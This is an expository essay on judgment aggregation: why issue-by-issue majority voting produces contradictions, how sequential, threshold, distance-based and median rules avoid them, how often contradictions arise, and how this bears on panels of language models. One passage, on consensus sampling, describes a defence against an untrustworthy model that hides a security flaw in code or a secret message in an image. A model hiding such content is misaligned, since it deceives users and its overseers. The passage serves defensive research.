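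The order can even lead a group to a decision that every member opposes. List adapts an example from Pettit in which a government can increase spending on any two of education, health care and defense, but must raise taxes to increase all three. Each of the three members wants a different pair of increases, and all oppose a tax rise. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise, and whichever increase comes up last fails for lack of money. If they leave taxes until the end, each increase passes by two votes to one, and the government has to raise taxes.

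Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013) found in *Unanimity Overruled* that sequential majority voting can overrule a unanimous group in a very large class of problems, not just budgets. The class includes rankings of four or more options and most problems of choosing a committee.

The ranked agenda rule avoids this by starting with the issues that have the largest majorities. Unanimous answers then come first, and they cannot conflict because every member accepts all of them. The government would reject the tax rise, though it would still need a tie-break to choose which spending increase to drop. But ordering the issues requires everyone's votes on all of them, which step-level aggregation does not provide.

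### Is dependence on the order a defect?

The objection to path dependence is that the order in which the group considers claims, rather than its members' views, may decide the outcome. If the group of experts says the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free, but only because somebody put that claim last on a list, a reader who takes the answer as the experts' considered opinion is mistaken.

But the order need not be arbitrary. List distinguishes an order in time from an order of priority, in which earlier claims carry more weight or come first in the reasoning. Letting earlier decisions bind later ones makes the most sense when the order reflects priority, or when there are good reasons to honor past decisions, as with legal precedents and public promises. In the weapons example, it is reasonable to establish the facts and the principle before deciding what to do, but hard to defend inferring that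 a country has weapons from the government's wish to attack it.

The same thought supports voting on reasons before verdicts in court. But Slavkovik notes that much of the legal literature on the problem is about when judges should decide by the reasons and when they should vote directly on the verdict. Lawyers therefore do not treat voting on reasons first as obviously right in every case.

Deciding causes before effects is also too simple as a general rule, because a group should start with whatever its members know best, which may be the effect. Suppose three agents are investigating a server. They consider whether its disk is full, whether a full disk would stop it from writing logs, and whether it has stopped writing them. The full disk would be the cause, but the agents can check the logs directly. If new entries are still appearing, they should infer from this either that the disk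 is not full or that a full disk doesn't stop the logs. It would be silly to vote on the disk and the mechanism first and then deduce that the logs have stopped.

The experts cannot yet check their forecast against the ice in 2050. Starting with p and "if p then q" seems sensible if they know more about emissions and climate mechanisms than about the ice itself. The case for this order is weaker if their doubts about q come from good evidence that p and "if p then q" leave out. List points out that even when everyone agrees on a special order, the group has to justify it if another order would have changed the result.

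### What carries over to a model's own text

List's model also applies to one person. Suppose someone finds each of these claims plausible on its own: young people should be free to plan their lives after school; if they should, compulsory national service is unjustifiable; national service reduces youth crime; and if it does, it is justifiable. With the same initial opinions and equally valid logic, they will conclude that national service is unjustifiable if they start with the claims about freedom, but justifiable if they start with those about crime. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use this model to analyze framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same decision is presented differently.

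A language model writing a long answer is in a similar position to a group voting in sequence, because it reads its earlier sentences before writing the next one. So are several models that extend a shared text, whether they vote on each sentence or mix their predictions token by token. Once a claim is in the text, later sentences tend to build on it. But this is only an analogy, because a sequential voting rule guarantees consistency by forcing the group to accept what follows from its earlier answers. Nothing forces models extending a text to do the same unless they notice the implication or separate software checks for it.

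Suppose the three experts are language models writing a report, and they choose each sentence by majority vote. They have written that emissions will pass the threshold and that, if so, the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free. If each model now votes for its own view about the ice, they will write that the ocean will not be ice-free, and the report will contradict itself. To avoid this, only one of Experts 2 and 3 needs to recognize what the text implies and vote for it, because Expert 1 would vote for "ice-free" anyway. But that model would have to reason from a sentence it rejects, since Expert 2 voted against the second sentence and Expert 3 against the first. The report would then be consistent, but its conclusion would depend on which sentences came first.

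Software could enforce the constraints if someone wrote them down in a form it can check, but the checking can take a lot of computing. In the procedure Baumeister and colleagues analyze, each issue after the first requires a test of whether the new answer is logically compatible with all the earlier ones. These tests can't run in parallel because each depends on the results before it. Ordinary prose usually has no list of constraints to test against.

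List holds the initial opinions fixed and changes only the order, but earlier text can change a language model's answer to a later question, even if the two are logically unrelated. So a model's conclusion can depend on the order of the questions even if its initial answers were consistent. To check whether they were, one could ask the model each question in a separate conversation. If those answers are complete and consistent, List's theorem rules out logical conflict among them as the cause, and the earlier text must have changed the model's answers in some other way.

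### Revising earlier steps

List mentions an alternative in which the group accepts its view on the new issue and revises earlier decisions to fit. This is appealing when the new issue exposes a mistake. If the server is still writing logs, for example, the agents should be able to withdraw their claim that the disk is full.

The order still matters if the group can revise its earlier decisions. Suppose the climate experts have accepted p and "if p then q", and then vote against q. They must give up one of the first two claims, but each has the same 2–1 majority. Dropping p leaves them with Expert 3's view, and dropping "if p then q" leaves them with Expert 2's. The latest vote now takes priority over the earlier ones, and the group needs another rule to choose what to drop.

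Deciding in sequence may also never finish. If the experts drop p, someone can ask for another vote on p, which will pass again. They could then drop "if p then q" to stay consistent, but that claim would also pass if they voted on it again, and they could restore it by accepting q. Another vote on q would fail, bringing them back to where they started. Every consistent set of answers goes against a majority on at least one of the three claims, so another vote can always overturn it. The group has to stop somewhere, and when it stops affects the result, just as the order does.

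Revising earlier steps is easiest when they are only text. Even then, the group must find and recheck every later statement that relied on the one it withdraws, which takes more work the longer the text is. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file may be unable to undo it. A system can collect its members' answers on all the issues before acting on any of them, but this takes extra deliberation and requires knowing in advance which issues will come up.

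## Conditions and rules that guarantee a consistent result

Many rules still guarantee a consistent result, because each impossibility theorem assumes several conditions at once and a group can drop any of them. Sequential rules guarantee consistency, but the result can depend on the order in which questions are decided. Panels can vote on criteria and derive the verdict from them, and software can repair inconsistent numbers after a vote. A system can also limit the questions it asks, rely on a pattern in its members' disagreement, require more votes for each answer, or adopt one member's complete output. If every step has one right answer, step-by-step voting can succeed without any of these precautions.

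### Rules that link only two issues

If an odd-sized group votes by majority on yes-or-no questions, its answers will be consistent as long as each member's own answers are consistent and no minimal inconsistent set contains more than two answers. A minimal inconsistent set is a group of answers that can't all be true together, but can be if any one is removed. Any two majorities share at least one member, so two contradictory answers could both win only if some member had voted for both.

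Suppose three agents each propose which optional features to turn on in a program, and every rule in the manual links two features, such as "encryption requires the key server" or "never run both caches". Because each rule links only two features, a feature-by-feature majority vote obeys the manual whenever all three proposals do. This guarantee no longer holds if the manual includes the three-feature rule that encryption requires either the key server or a local key file. Two agents might turn on encryption, one with the key server and the other with the key file, while the third leaves everything off. The majority vote then turns on encryption without any source of keys.

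However, the system then can't include a verdict that depends on two or more other answers, which excludes the reviewers' approval rule and most decisions that people want explained.

When agents estimate quantities, taking the median or the average can give inconsistent results even with only two linked issues. Suppose three agents estimate that a server's clock is 3 minutes slow, 1 minute fast and 2 minutes fast. The median estimate is that the clock is 1 minute fast, but the median size of the error is 2 minutes. The medians conflict because the agent with the lowest estimate of how fast the clock is has the highest estimate of the error's size, while the other two agents stay in the same order.

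### Disagreement along a single line

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, found a pattern of disagreement that makes majority voting safe however complicated the constraints are. A group has unidimensional alignment if its members can stand in a row so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. Here are five reviewers, from the most lenient to the strictest:

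| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Safe | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Approve | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

The majority's answers are exactly those of Reviewer 3, the middle member, because the larger side on each question must include the person in the middle. The group's judgment set is therefore consistent, since that member's is. If the number of members is even, the group accepts whatever both middle members accept and is tied wherever they disagree.

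The original reviewers A, B and C can't line up like this. Each is alone on one question and so would have to stand at an end of the row, but a row has only two ends.

List interprets this to mean that the members disagree about the answers but agree on what their disagreement is about. For example, they might range from liberal to conservative, with a different cut-off point for each proposition. Nobody needs to know the order, because the system only takes majority votes. The members can line up differently on different topics, as long as the topics have no logical connection.

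Alignment is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. *Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives several other conditions. The most general extends a condition that the economist Amartya Sen proposed for rankings. One version of it, called value restriction, requires every minimal inconsistent set to contain two answers that no member holds together. Those two answers cannot both win a majority, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to hold both. In the reviewers' case, A holds "works" with "safe", B holds "works" with "reject", and C holds "safe" with "reject". A panel of any odd size that lacked one of these three types of reviewer could not reach an inconsistent result by majority vote.

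For quantities, Dietrich and List use a condition called comonotonicity. It holds if, for any two members, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every issue. The three GDP experts violate it, since Expert 1 has a higher figure than Expert 2 for output per worker but a lower one for the number of workers. Suppose the same figures had gone together differently:

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
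|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 87 | 25 | 2,175 |
| Middle estimate | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| High estimate | 116 | 39 | 4,524 |

All the medians now come from the same expert, so they are consistent. The averages still aren't, because the average output times the average workforce is 3,090 billion euros, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,152 billion.

The median also works if some quantities rise along the row of members while others fall, because the middle member is the same from either end. A rule that always takes the lowest figure does not work in this case, because it would take some figures from one end of the row and some from the other.

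The group gives up universality, because consistency is guaranteed only when the members' answers are aligned, and a designer can't promise in advance that they will be. The closest AI equivalent would be a panel of judges that agree on how well a piece of work does on each criterion and differ only in strictness. Copies of one model told to be lenient, normal or strict might come close, but their votes would carry little independent information. Models with different training are more useful as a check because they detect different faults, which is how B and C came to disagree.

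### Thresholds that force an overlap

A group can also require more than a simple majority. Suppose the largest minimal inconsistent set contains k answers. List explains that if the group accepts an answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do, the answers it accepts are always consistent.

The proof that excluded strong path dependence also works here. Fewer than 1/k of the members reject each accepted answer, so any k accepted answers have at least one supporter in common. Since that member is consistent, the k answers are consistent with each other. For the reviewers' approval rule, k is 3, so the threshold is again more than two-thirds.

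The threshold has to be more than (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. Suppose that approval also requires documentation, so that "works", "safe", "documented" and "reject" form a minimal inconsistent set of four. If each of four reviewers disagrees with a different one of these answers, all four answers have 75% support, and a threshold of exactly 75% would accept them all.

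The drawback is that such rules leave many questions undecided. In the original example, every answer has at most two votes out of three, so the reviewers' report would be blank. More criteria make this worse. With ten criteria and a verdict, k is 11, and a panel of up to eleven members needs unanimity. List mentions the United Nations Security Council as a body whose consensual culture might suit such rules, but warns that they let small minorities block any judgment.

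The group may also fail to accept something that follows from what it has accepted, as the nine climate experts did when p and "if p then q" had enough votes but q did not. Software could add q afterwards without creating a contradiction, but the answer on q would then depend on the votes on other issues. List reports that, for large classes of problems, the only rules that ensure the group accepts all such consequences and also satisfy issuewise independence and the other usual conditions are oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly what every member of some fixed subgroup accepts. If all members have equal standing, the rule must be unanimity.

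The same problem arises when thresholds turn probabilities into yes-or-no answers. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments*, Ivanovska and Slavkovik (2019) combine likelihoods from several sources to produce such answers, for instance on whether to recommend a hotel. They accept a statement if its combined likelihood reaches a chosen threshold, and require the thresholds for a statement and its negation to add up to more than 1. This prevents the system from accepting both, but may leave some issues unanswered.

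But it doesn't prevent every contradiction. Suppose that exactly one of three equally likely faults caused an outage. "It wasn't the first fault" has a probability of two-thirds, and so do the corresponding statements about the other two. A system with a threshold of 60% would accept all three statements and conclude that none of the faults caused the outage. A threshold above two-thirds would avoid this, for the same reason as with votes.

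### Abstaining when models disagree

Leaving a question open is more acceptable if the system can pass it to a human or refuse the request. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that returns an output only if several models could plausibly have produced it. The method is meant to protect against an untrustworthy model that hides a security flaw in a program or a secret message in a picture, which nobody may be able to detect by inspecting the output.

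The system picks one of its models at random and draws a complete output y from it. It then asks every model how likely it would have been to produce y, and accepts y with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

where s is the number of models that the designer assumes are safe. If the system rejects y, it tries again, and after R failed attempts it abstains.

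Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If each model would produce y with probability 0.01, the ratio is 1 and the system accepts y. If the probabilities are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.10, the ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.04, so the system has a 25% chance of accepting y. If two of the models would never produce y, the system always rejects it, whatever the third model's probability.

Kalai and colleagues proved that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. Suppose s is 2, R is 10, and two of three models each produce something unsafe once in a million times. The limit is then one in 100,000, whatever the third model does. Nobody has to define "unsafe" for the system, because the proof covers every possible set of unsafe outputs.

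How often the system abstains depends on how much the models overlap. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstention is at most 0.9^R, or about 35% for R = 10 and 4% for R = 30. Raising R from 10 to 30 also triples the upper limit on risk.

A small experiment used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random gives an unsafe picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4. The test was easy because the two safe sources drew from the same image model, which made their overlap as large as possible, and the unsafe source put all its probability on its own pictures. Independently trained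 language models may overlap very little, especially on long texts, where the overlap can shrink exponentially with length, so the method is better suited to short, tightly specified answers.

Consensus sampling is only loosely similar to a high voting threshold, which guards against logical conflict among good models. Consensus sampling guards against a bad minority of models, and it evaluates complete outputs, so it can't splice together parts that no model would combine.

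Abstention has drawbacks too, and *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant that abstains less often. It keeps the rejected candidates, and when its attempts run out, it decides at random whether to abstain or return one of the best-supported candidates. Any output it returns this way has already failed the acceptance test once.

### Choosing one complete output

Any system that returns one member's complete output unchanged, as global plurality voting does, is consistent if its members are. The system can choose the most common output or the one closest to all the others. The constraints don't have to be written down, which makes this approach attractive for ordinary text.

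The choice of method still matters. Suppose seven reviewers judge a change as follows:

| Reviewers | Works | Safe | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | yes | yes | yes |
| Two | yes | no | no |
| Two | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

The most common judgment set approves the change, although four of the seven reviewers reject it and the issue-by-issue majorities are consistent. A distance-based rule avoids this by picking the consistent judgment set with the fewest total disagreements with the members across all issues, a count known as the Hamming distance. The first row of the table has 10 disagreements, the second 8 and the third 11, so the rule picks the second, which is also the majority's. When the majority's answers are consistent, such a rule always returns them, because the majority's answer on each issue has the fewest disagreements.

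It is less helpful for the original three reviewers because it produces a three-way tie, as choosing the most common set did. Each reviewer's judgment set has a total of four disagreements with the other two. Rejecting the change on every count would be worse, with five disagreements in total.

A distance-based rule can also choose an output that no member proposed. If three agents each want to release a different pair of three patches, and any combination is possible, releasing all three differs from each agent's choice by only one patch, which gives the lowest total distance. To prevent this, the system can choose the submitted output with the lowest total distance, which could be called the output of the most representative member.

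This restriction at most doubles the total distance. Suppose the consistent set with the lowest total distance from the n members has a total of D. The member closest to that set is at most D/n away from it, so choosing that member's output instead adds at most D/n to the distance from each member, or D in total.

The restriction also greatly reduces computation. Finding the most representative of ten members takes only 45 comparisons between pairs of outputs. By contrast, a full distance-based rule has to find the best combination of answers that satisfies the constraints, which is NP-hard in general, and thirty yes-or-no issues have more than a billion combinations. Slavkovik describes the amount of computation that judgment aggregation needs as a strong shortcoming, though programmers have found ways to speed up many other difficult logic problems.

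All these methods give up issuewise independence and are open to manipulation. Suppose the system in the seven-reviewer example takes the most common judgment set. The two strictest reviewers can then block the change by falsely saying that it works, even though everyone's vote on approval stays the same. Their judgments now match those of the pair above them in the table, and the four outnumber the three who approve.

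This approach is common in language-model systems. In a method called self-consistency, software draws several answers from a model and keeps the most common one. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) analyzes such votes with a fixed number of samples and shows that recurring wrong answers affect which answer wins. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, that answer will probably win if the model never repeats a mistake, but will probably lose if one mistake turns up 40% of the time. The paper also gives an exact rule for stopping early. For example, if one answer has nine votes after 14 of 20 samples and no other has more than two, the last six samples can't change the winner.

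Long texts rarely match word for word, so the software has to compare them by similarity in meaning. If it measures similarity poorly, it may choose a poor text, but it can't make a consistent text inconsistent. It also doesn't remove contradictions from the text it chooses, and it can't combine one member's good introduction with another's good conclusion.

### Steps with a single right answer

True statements never contradict each other, so combining agents step by step can't produce incoherent results if every step is correct. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested how long a system can keep getting every step right on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution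 takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models working alone mostly succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

The researchers' system, MAKER, calls gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model, separately for every move. Each call gives the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these are often signs of faulty reasoning.

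Suppose that a single answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, that all wrong answers are the same. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the vote gives the right answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.999, a system without voting would almost certainly make an error within a million steps. With a lead of three, the vote fails about once in a billion steps, so the chance of finishing all million without an error is about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

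MAKER solved the puzzle without error. Most steps needed only three votes, though one took 18 rounds. The formula assumes independent errors, and the researchers tested this beforehand by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps. No step went wrong both times. But in the full run, some steps produced two wrong answers in a row more often than chance would predict. Discarding suspicious answers removed many of these cases.

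The design also explains why no paradox arose. The calls vote on the move and the resulting position as a pair, so the software can't combine one call's move with another's position. Each new call starts from the agreed position, which contains all the information needed to find the next move. No call has its own plan for the whole puzzle that an earlier vote could have upset.

These conditions are narrow. Meyerson and colleagues require that the model be likely to find a correct answer at each step and that no wrong answer be more likely. If p, the chance of a right answer at a step, is 0.4 and all the wrong answers are the same, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a right answer from 40% to 23%. One such step in a million can ruin the result. The researchers used an estimate of p to choose the model and the size of the lead. They could make that estimate easily because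 they already knew the right answer to every step, which is rare in real tasks.

The prompt also contained the strategy. The researchers distinguish carrying out a plan from having the ideas behind it, and they tested only the former. They say that steps requiring ideas may involve uncertainty that voting can't remove. In a preliminary experiment, they let agents vote on how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers, with promising results. But when several plans are good, there is no single right answer for the votes to settle on. No call in MAKER receives the whole task, so none can assess where the plan is leading, and people have to judge it beforehand.

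*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for businesses and states its assumptions. Each step must have a uniquely determined, checkable answer, each model must be wrong less than half the time, and errors must be independent. Five models that are each wrong 5% of the time would then give a wrong majority in about 0.1% of cases. However, the paper lists summarizing as a suitable step, although a document has many good summaries. Independence is also doubtful, because samples from one model can be strongly correlated. The paper reports that the system is 14,700 times more reliable than a single agent, which is the ratio between a 5% error rate and its target of 3.4 errors per million.

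| Approach | What it requires | What it gives up | Similar AI procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that link two issues | Yes-or-no issues and an odd number of members | Verdicts that depend on several answers | Agents voting on program settings |
| Ordered disagreement | Members who line up the same way on every issue | Universality | Judges that differ only in strictness |
| High threshold | Support from more than (k − 1)/k of members | Answers to disputed questions | Consensus sampling, loosely |
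| One complete output | Complete and consistent outputs from the members | Issuewise independence | Keeping the most common of several samples |
| Single right answers | Steps that models usually get right, with mostly independent errors | Steps that need planning or judgment | MAKER |

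## How often contradictions should be expected

Every safeguard against contradiction has drawbacks, and whether one is worth using depends on how often voting issue by issue would produce contradictions without it. The impossibility theorems don't show how often that would happen, because a single combination of votes that leads to a contradiction is enough to prove them.

Under the rule that a change must work and be safe, each of the three reviewers can consistently hold one of four views: accept both criteria, only "works", only "safe", or neither. If each reviewer picks a view at random, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations. The majority contradicts itself only if one reviewer accepts both criteria, another accepts only "works" and the third accepts only "safe". The reviewers can hold these three views in six ways, so the probability is 6/64, or about 9.4%.

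Real reviewers do better than guess. Suppose the change does work and is safe, each reviewer has a probability c of being right about each criterion, and all these judgments are independent. A reviewer then accepts both criteria with probability c² and accepts only "works" with probability c(1 − c), and the same goes for only "safe". The probability of a contradiction is

6 × c² × (c(1 − c))²

The expected contradiction rate is 9.8% for c = 0.8 and 3.9% for c = 0.9. It peaks at 13.2% when c is two-thirds, so moderately good reviewers produce more contradictions than reviewers who guess.

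Contradictions are rarer when the change is bad. With c = 0.8, the rate is 2.5% if the change fails one criterion and 0.6% if it fails both. A system that mostly receives bad changes could therefore run for a long time before anyone noticed the problem.

Adding criteria makes contradictions much more likely. The table covers the case where the change meets every criterion and approval requires all of them. The last column gives the accuracy members need for large groups to avoid contradictions.

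| Criteria | Contradictions among three reviewers, c = 0.9 | Accuracy needed in large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 0.707 |
| 3 | 9.9% | 0.794 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.871 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.933 |

With ten criteria, each reviewer is right about all ten only 35% of the time, so most reviewers usually find some reason to reject the change. But their reasons usually differ, so the majority overrules each one.

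### Larger groups

In a large group, the share of members who accept "works" and the share who accept "safe" will both be close to c, and the share who approve will be close to c². If c is above 0.5 and c² is below 0.5, both criteria win but approval loses, so the group contradicts itself. This happens when c is between 0.5 and √0.5, which is about 0.707. For k criteria, the upper limit is the k-th root of 0.5.

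List (2002) proved in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* that, as the group grows, the probability of a contradiction approaches 1 if c is between 0.5 and this threshold, and 0 if c is higher. If the change fails at least one criterion, the probability approaches 0 for any c above 0.5. The working paper later appeared in a journal as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005).

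"Large" can mean very large. List calculated the probability of a contradiction for several distributions of views. Each distribution is written here as the percentages of members expected to accept both criteria, only the first, only the second, and neither.

| Distribution of views | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
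| 33, 33, 33, 1 | 22% | 62% | 99.9% | about 100% |
| 49, 20, 20, 11 | 12% | 36% | 58% | 74% |
| 51, 20, 20, 9 | 12% | 34% | 42% | 26% |
| 55, 20, 20, 5 | 13% | 30% | 16% | 0.1% |

The first row levels off at 25% because each criterion wins about half the time, so both win a quarter of the time, while a large group almost never approves. The third and fourth rows lie on opposite sides of the threshold and have opposite limits, but their rates are nearly the same for a panel of eleven. In the last row, the rate more than doubles before it falls. The rate also rises before falling for independent reviewers who are right 80% of the time. On good changes, it goes from 9.8% with three members to 13.8% with five, but is below 1% with 101. Being above the threshold therefore does little to prevent contradictions in panels of the size people usually build.

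The cycles of Condorcet's voting paradox seem to be rare in elections, but that doesn't mean contradictions will be rare too. List compared the two under similar assumptions. If voters are even slightly more likely to favor the best option than any other, the probability of a cycle goes to 0 as the electorate grows. But if members are only slightly better than chance at judging each of two true premises, the probability of a contradiction goes to 1 as the group grows.

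### Members who differ

List's results assume that all members have the same probabilities. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, dropped this assumption. In their model, an opponent who wants a contradiction picks each member's probabilities from a fixed set of distributions over the consistent views. Members can have different distributions, but each distribution must give every consistent view at least some small probability. The members then vote independently according to their distributions.

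Liu and Xia proved that, as the number of members n grows, the worst-case likelihood of a contradiction must either be zero, shrink exponentially, shrink in proportion to 1/√n, or stay above some fixed level. The 1/√n case arises only if the verdict repeats or reverses a single premise, and the contradiction then comes from the rule breaking a tie differently on the two issues. If the verdict depends on two or more criteria, contradictions therefore either disappear quickly or persist as the group grows. The result covers any number of premises, any logical link between them and the verdict, and any voting thresholds.

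The average of the members' probabilities determines which case applies. In one of Liu and Xia's examples, every member accepts both criteria with a probability of 64% or 70%, so every possible average gives a clear and consistent majority. In their simulations, the worst-case likelihood of a contradiction halved with about every 14 additional members. In another example, the menu contains the uniform distribution and one that gives a member a 32% chance of accepting both criteria, 32% of accepting only the first, 32% of accepting only the second and 4% of accepting neither. The likelihood of a contradiction in large groups then ranged from about 25%, if the opponent wanted to avoid contradictions, to nearly 100%, if the opponent wanted to cause them.

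Testing each type of member separately can miss this. Suppose that for a given change, model A outputs "works" 90% of the time, "safe" 45% and "approve" 40%, while model B outputs "works" 45%, "safe" 90% and "approve" 40%. A large panel of A's copies would find that the change works but is unsafe, and a large panel of B's copies would find that it is safe but doesn't work. Both panels would reject it, which is consistent with their findings. But in a large panel with equal numbers of each, about two-thirds of members would find that the change works, about two-thirds would find it safe, and only 40% would approve it. That panel would almost certainly contradict itself by rejecting a change it had found to work and be safe.

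### Competence that depends on the case

In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List extended the analysis to quantities and to any number of linked issues. They call a member competent on an issue if, whatever the situation, the member has a better than even chance of not overestimating the true value and a better than even chance of not underestimating it. They prove (Theorem 4) that if members are independent, equally competent, and competent on every issue, the median becomes more accurate on every issue as the group grows, and its probability of being exactly right approaches 1. The probability of an inconsistency therefore approaches 0, because the true values are consistent.

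This agrees with List's threshold, because "every issue" includes the verdict. A reviewer who is right about each criterion 60% of the time approves a good change only 36% of the time, and so is not competent on approval. For quantities, the assumption is stronger than it looks, because both chances can exceed one half only if the member sometimes gets the value exactly right. Otherwise they would add up to 1. Experts who estimate GDP to the last euro would almost never get it exactly right, so the theorem doesn't guarantee them exact consistency.

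Dietrich and List consider the assumptions very unrealistic, though they can easily relax one of them, because members need only be competent on average rather than equally competent. Independence is harder to defend, because members may have talked to each other or relied on the same evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), Dietrich and List had already said that the classical model's convergence to certainty seemed unrealistic. Guaranteed competence is also doubtful, because some evidence misleads nearly everyone who sees it.

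Theorem 5 allows for both problems. It treats shared evidence and other common influences as part of the situation, and members need to be independent only once the situation is fixed. It also requires only a tendency to be competent. A member's chance of being right may fall below one half in some situations, but it must be at least as likely to exceed one half by any given amount as to fall short by that amount. Larger groups are still more accurate on each issue where members have this tendency, but their accuracy approaches 100% only if members are always competent on that issue. Otherwise, consistency in the long run is no longer guaranteed.

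For example, suppose that reviewers are right about each criterion 80% of the time on most good changes, but only 60% of the time on the 10% with confusing documentation. They approve the clear ones with probability 64% and the confusing ones with probability 36%, so they tend to be competent on approval. Even a very large group will contradict itself on about 10% of good changes. If the documentation instead convinced nearly everyone that a safe change was dangerous, the group would report that the change works but is unsafe and must be rejected, which is consistent but wrong.

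### Fewer contradictions, more shared error

Members who always give identical, consistent answers can't produce a contradiction, but they also can't correct each other, so a panel that contradicts itself less often can be wrong more often. With c = 0.8 and a good change, a panel of three independent reviewers contradicts itself 9.8% of the time, and its majority is wrong about whether the change works 10.4% of the time. If all three instead copy one reviewer's answers, the contradictions disappear, but the error rate rises to 20%. If they copy half the time, at random, the panel contradicts itself 4.9% of the time and the error rate is 15.2%.

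Contradictions become more likely when members disagree in too regular a pattern. For three independent members with the same probabilities, the chance of a contradiction is at most 6/27, or about 22%. But if one reviewer reliably overlooks problems, another sees only safety problems and the third sees only bugs, the group can contradict itself on every change that might raise concerns about both safety and bugs.

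A single member's judgments on the two criteria can also depend on each other. List assumes that being right about one criterion doesn't make a member more likely to be right about the other, and warns that the results depend heavily on this assumption. If each member is either right about both or wrong about both, there are no contradictions. For an intermediate case, suppose c is 0.8 and the correlation between a reviewer being right about one criterion and being right about the other is 0.5. The reviewer then accepts both criteria 72% of the time and each criterion alone 8% of the time, which lowers the contradiction rate for three reviewers from 9.8% to 2.8%.

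### Counts from the Supreme Court

The best-documented cases come from the United States Supreme Court. *The Paradox of McDonald v. City of Chicago* (Cohen, 2011) analyzes a 2010 decision on whether the constitutional right to own a handgun binds states and cities as well as the federal government. The lawyers argued that either of two clauses of the Fourteenth Amendment was enough to bind states and cities.

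| | Due Process Clause applies it | Privileges or Immunities Clause applies it | Right binds the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four justices | yes | no | yes |
| Justice Thomas | no | yes | yes |
| Four dissenters | no | no | no |
| Majority | no, 5–4 | no, 8–1 | yes, 5–4 |

The Court decides cases by voting on the outcome, so the right prevailed even though majorities rejected both arguments for it. Cohen writes that such paradoxes have occurred at the Court at least two dozen times.

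Turning this count into a rate would require finding all the cases in which the justices faced at least two linked issues and could have split in the necessary way. Still, two dozen in more than two centuries is few compared with List's groups of random members, which would contradict themselves in 9% of cases with three members and 22% with eleven. One likely reason is that justices often line up along a single spectrum, which prevents contradictions. Cohen follows the legal scholar Maxwell Stearns in holding that the paradox requires issues on which they don't line up this way. Justices can also see a contradiction coming and change their votes. Stearns and Michael Abramowicz have argued that a wish to avoid a contradiction explains the voting in *Bush v. Gore*, the case that settled the 2000 presidential election.

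The count also depends on how one reads the opinions. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), a former coal company argued that a law violated the Constitution both by taking its property and by denying it due process. Four justices accepted the first argument and wrote that they need not address the second. In *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox*, Cohen counts them as rejecting the due process argument because their opinion was plainly hostile to it. A stricter reader might record no answer from them, which would leave no clear majority on due process and therefore no paradox.

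Even the number of issues in a case is open to dispute. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), the parties asked only whether taxpayers could sue over certain government spending. Six justices thought an earlier decision, *Flast*, allowed the suit, and seven declined to overrule *Flast*, but five held that the taxpayers couldn't sue. The paradox arose because two justices considered whether to overrule *Flast*, a question the parties hadn't raised. Earlier scholars had identified roughly twenty paradoxes in all, and Cohen found eleven cases of this type that they had overlooked or misclassified. The parties directly urged the Court to overrule the precedent in only four of the eleven.

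There is little evidence from other groups. Liu and Xia attribute this to a lack of data, since many of the classic applications are rare, important and private. List points to the California vote on three environmental measures, where few voters backed the winning combination, but calls this evidence anecdotal. Voters would presumably have rejected that combination if they had voted on it as a package.

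### Which assumptions AI groups break

If software samples copies of one model separately with the same prompt, the samples are independent for that prompt, and List's convergence result applies directly. Suppose the model says "works" 65% of the time, "safe" 65% and "approve" 40%. Three samples may happen to agree, but a contradiction becomes more certain as the software takes more samples. Across prompts the samples are not independent, because whatever makes a task hard for one copy makes it hard for all of them. Votes from different models can also be strongly correlated, so it isn't safe to multiply their error rates as if they were independent.

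At temperatures near zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, which violates Liu and Xia's requirement that every view have some minimum probability. Copies of one model will then hardly ever contradict each other. A panel of different models will contradict itself on a given task either nearly always or nearly never, so its overall rate will depend on the mix of tasks rather than on random sampling.

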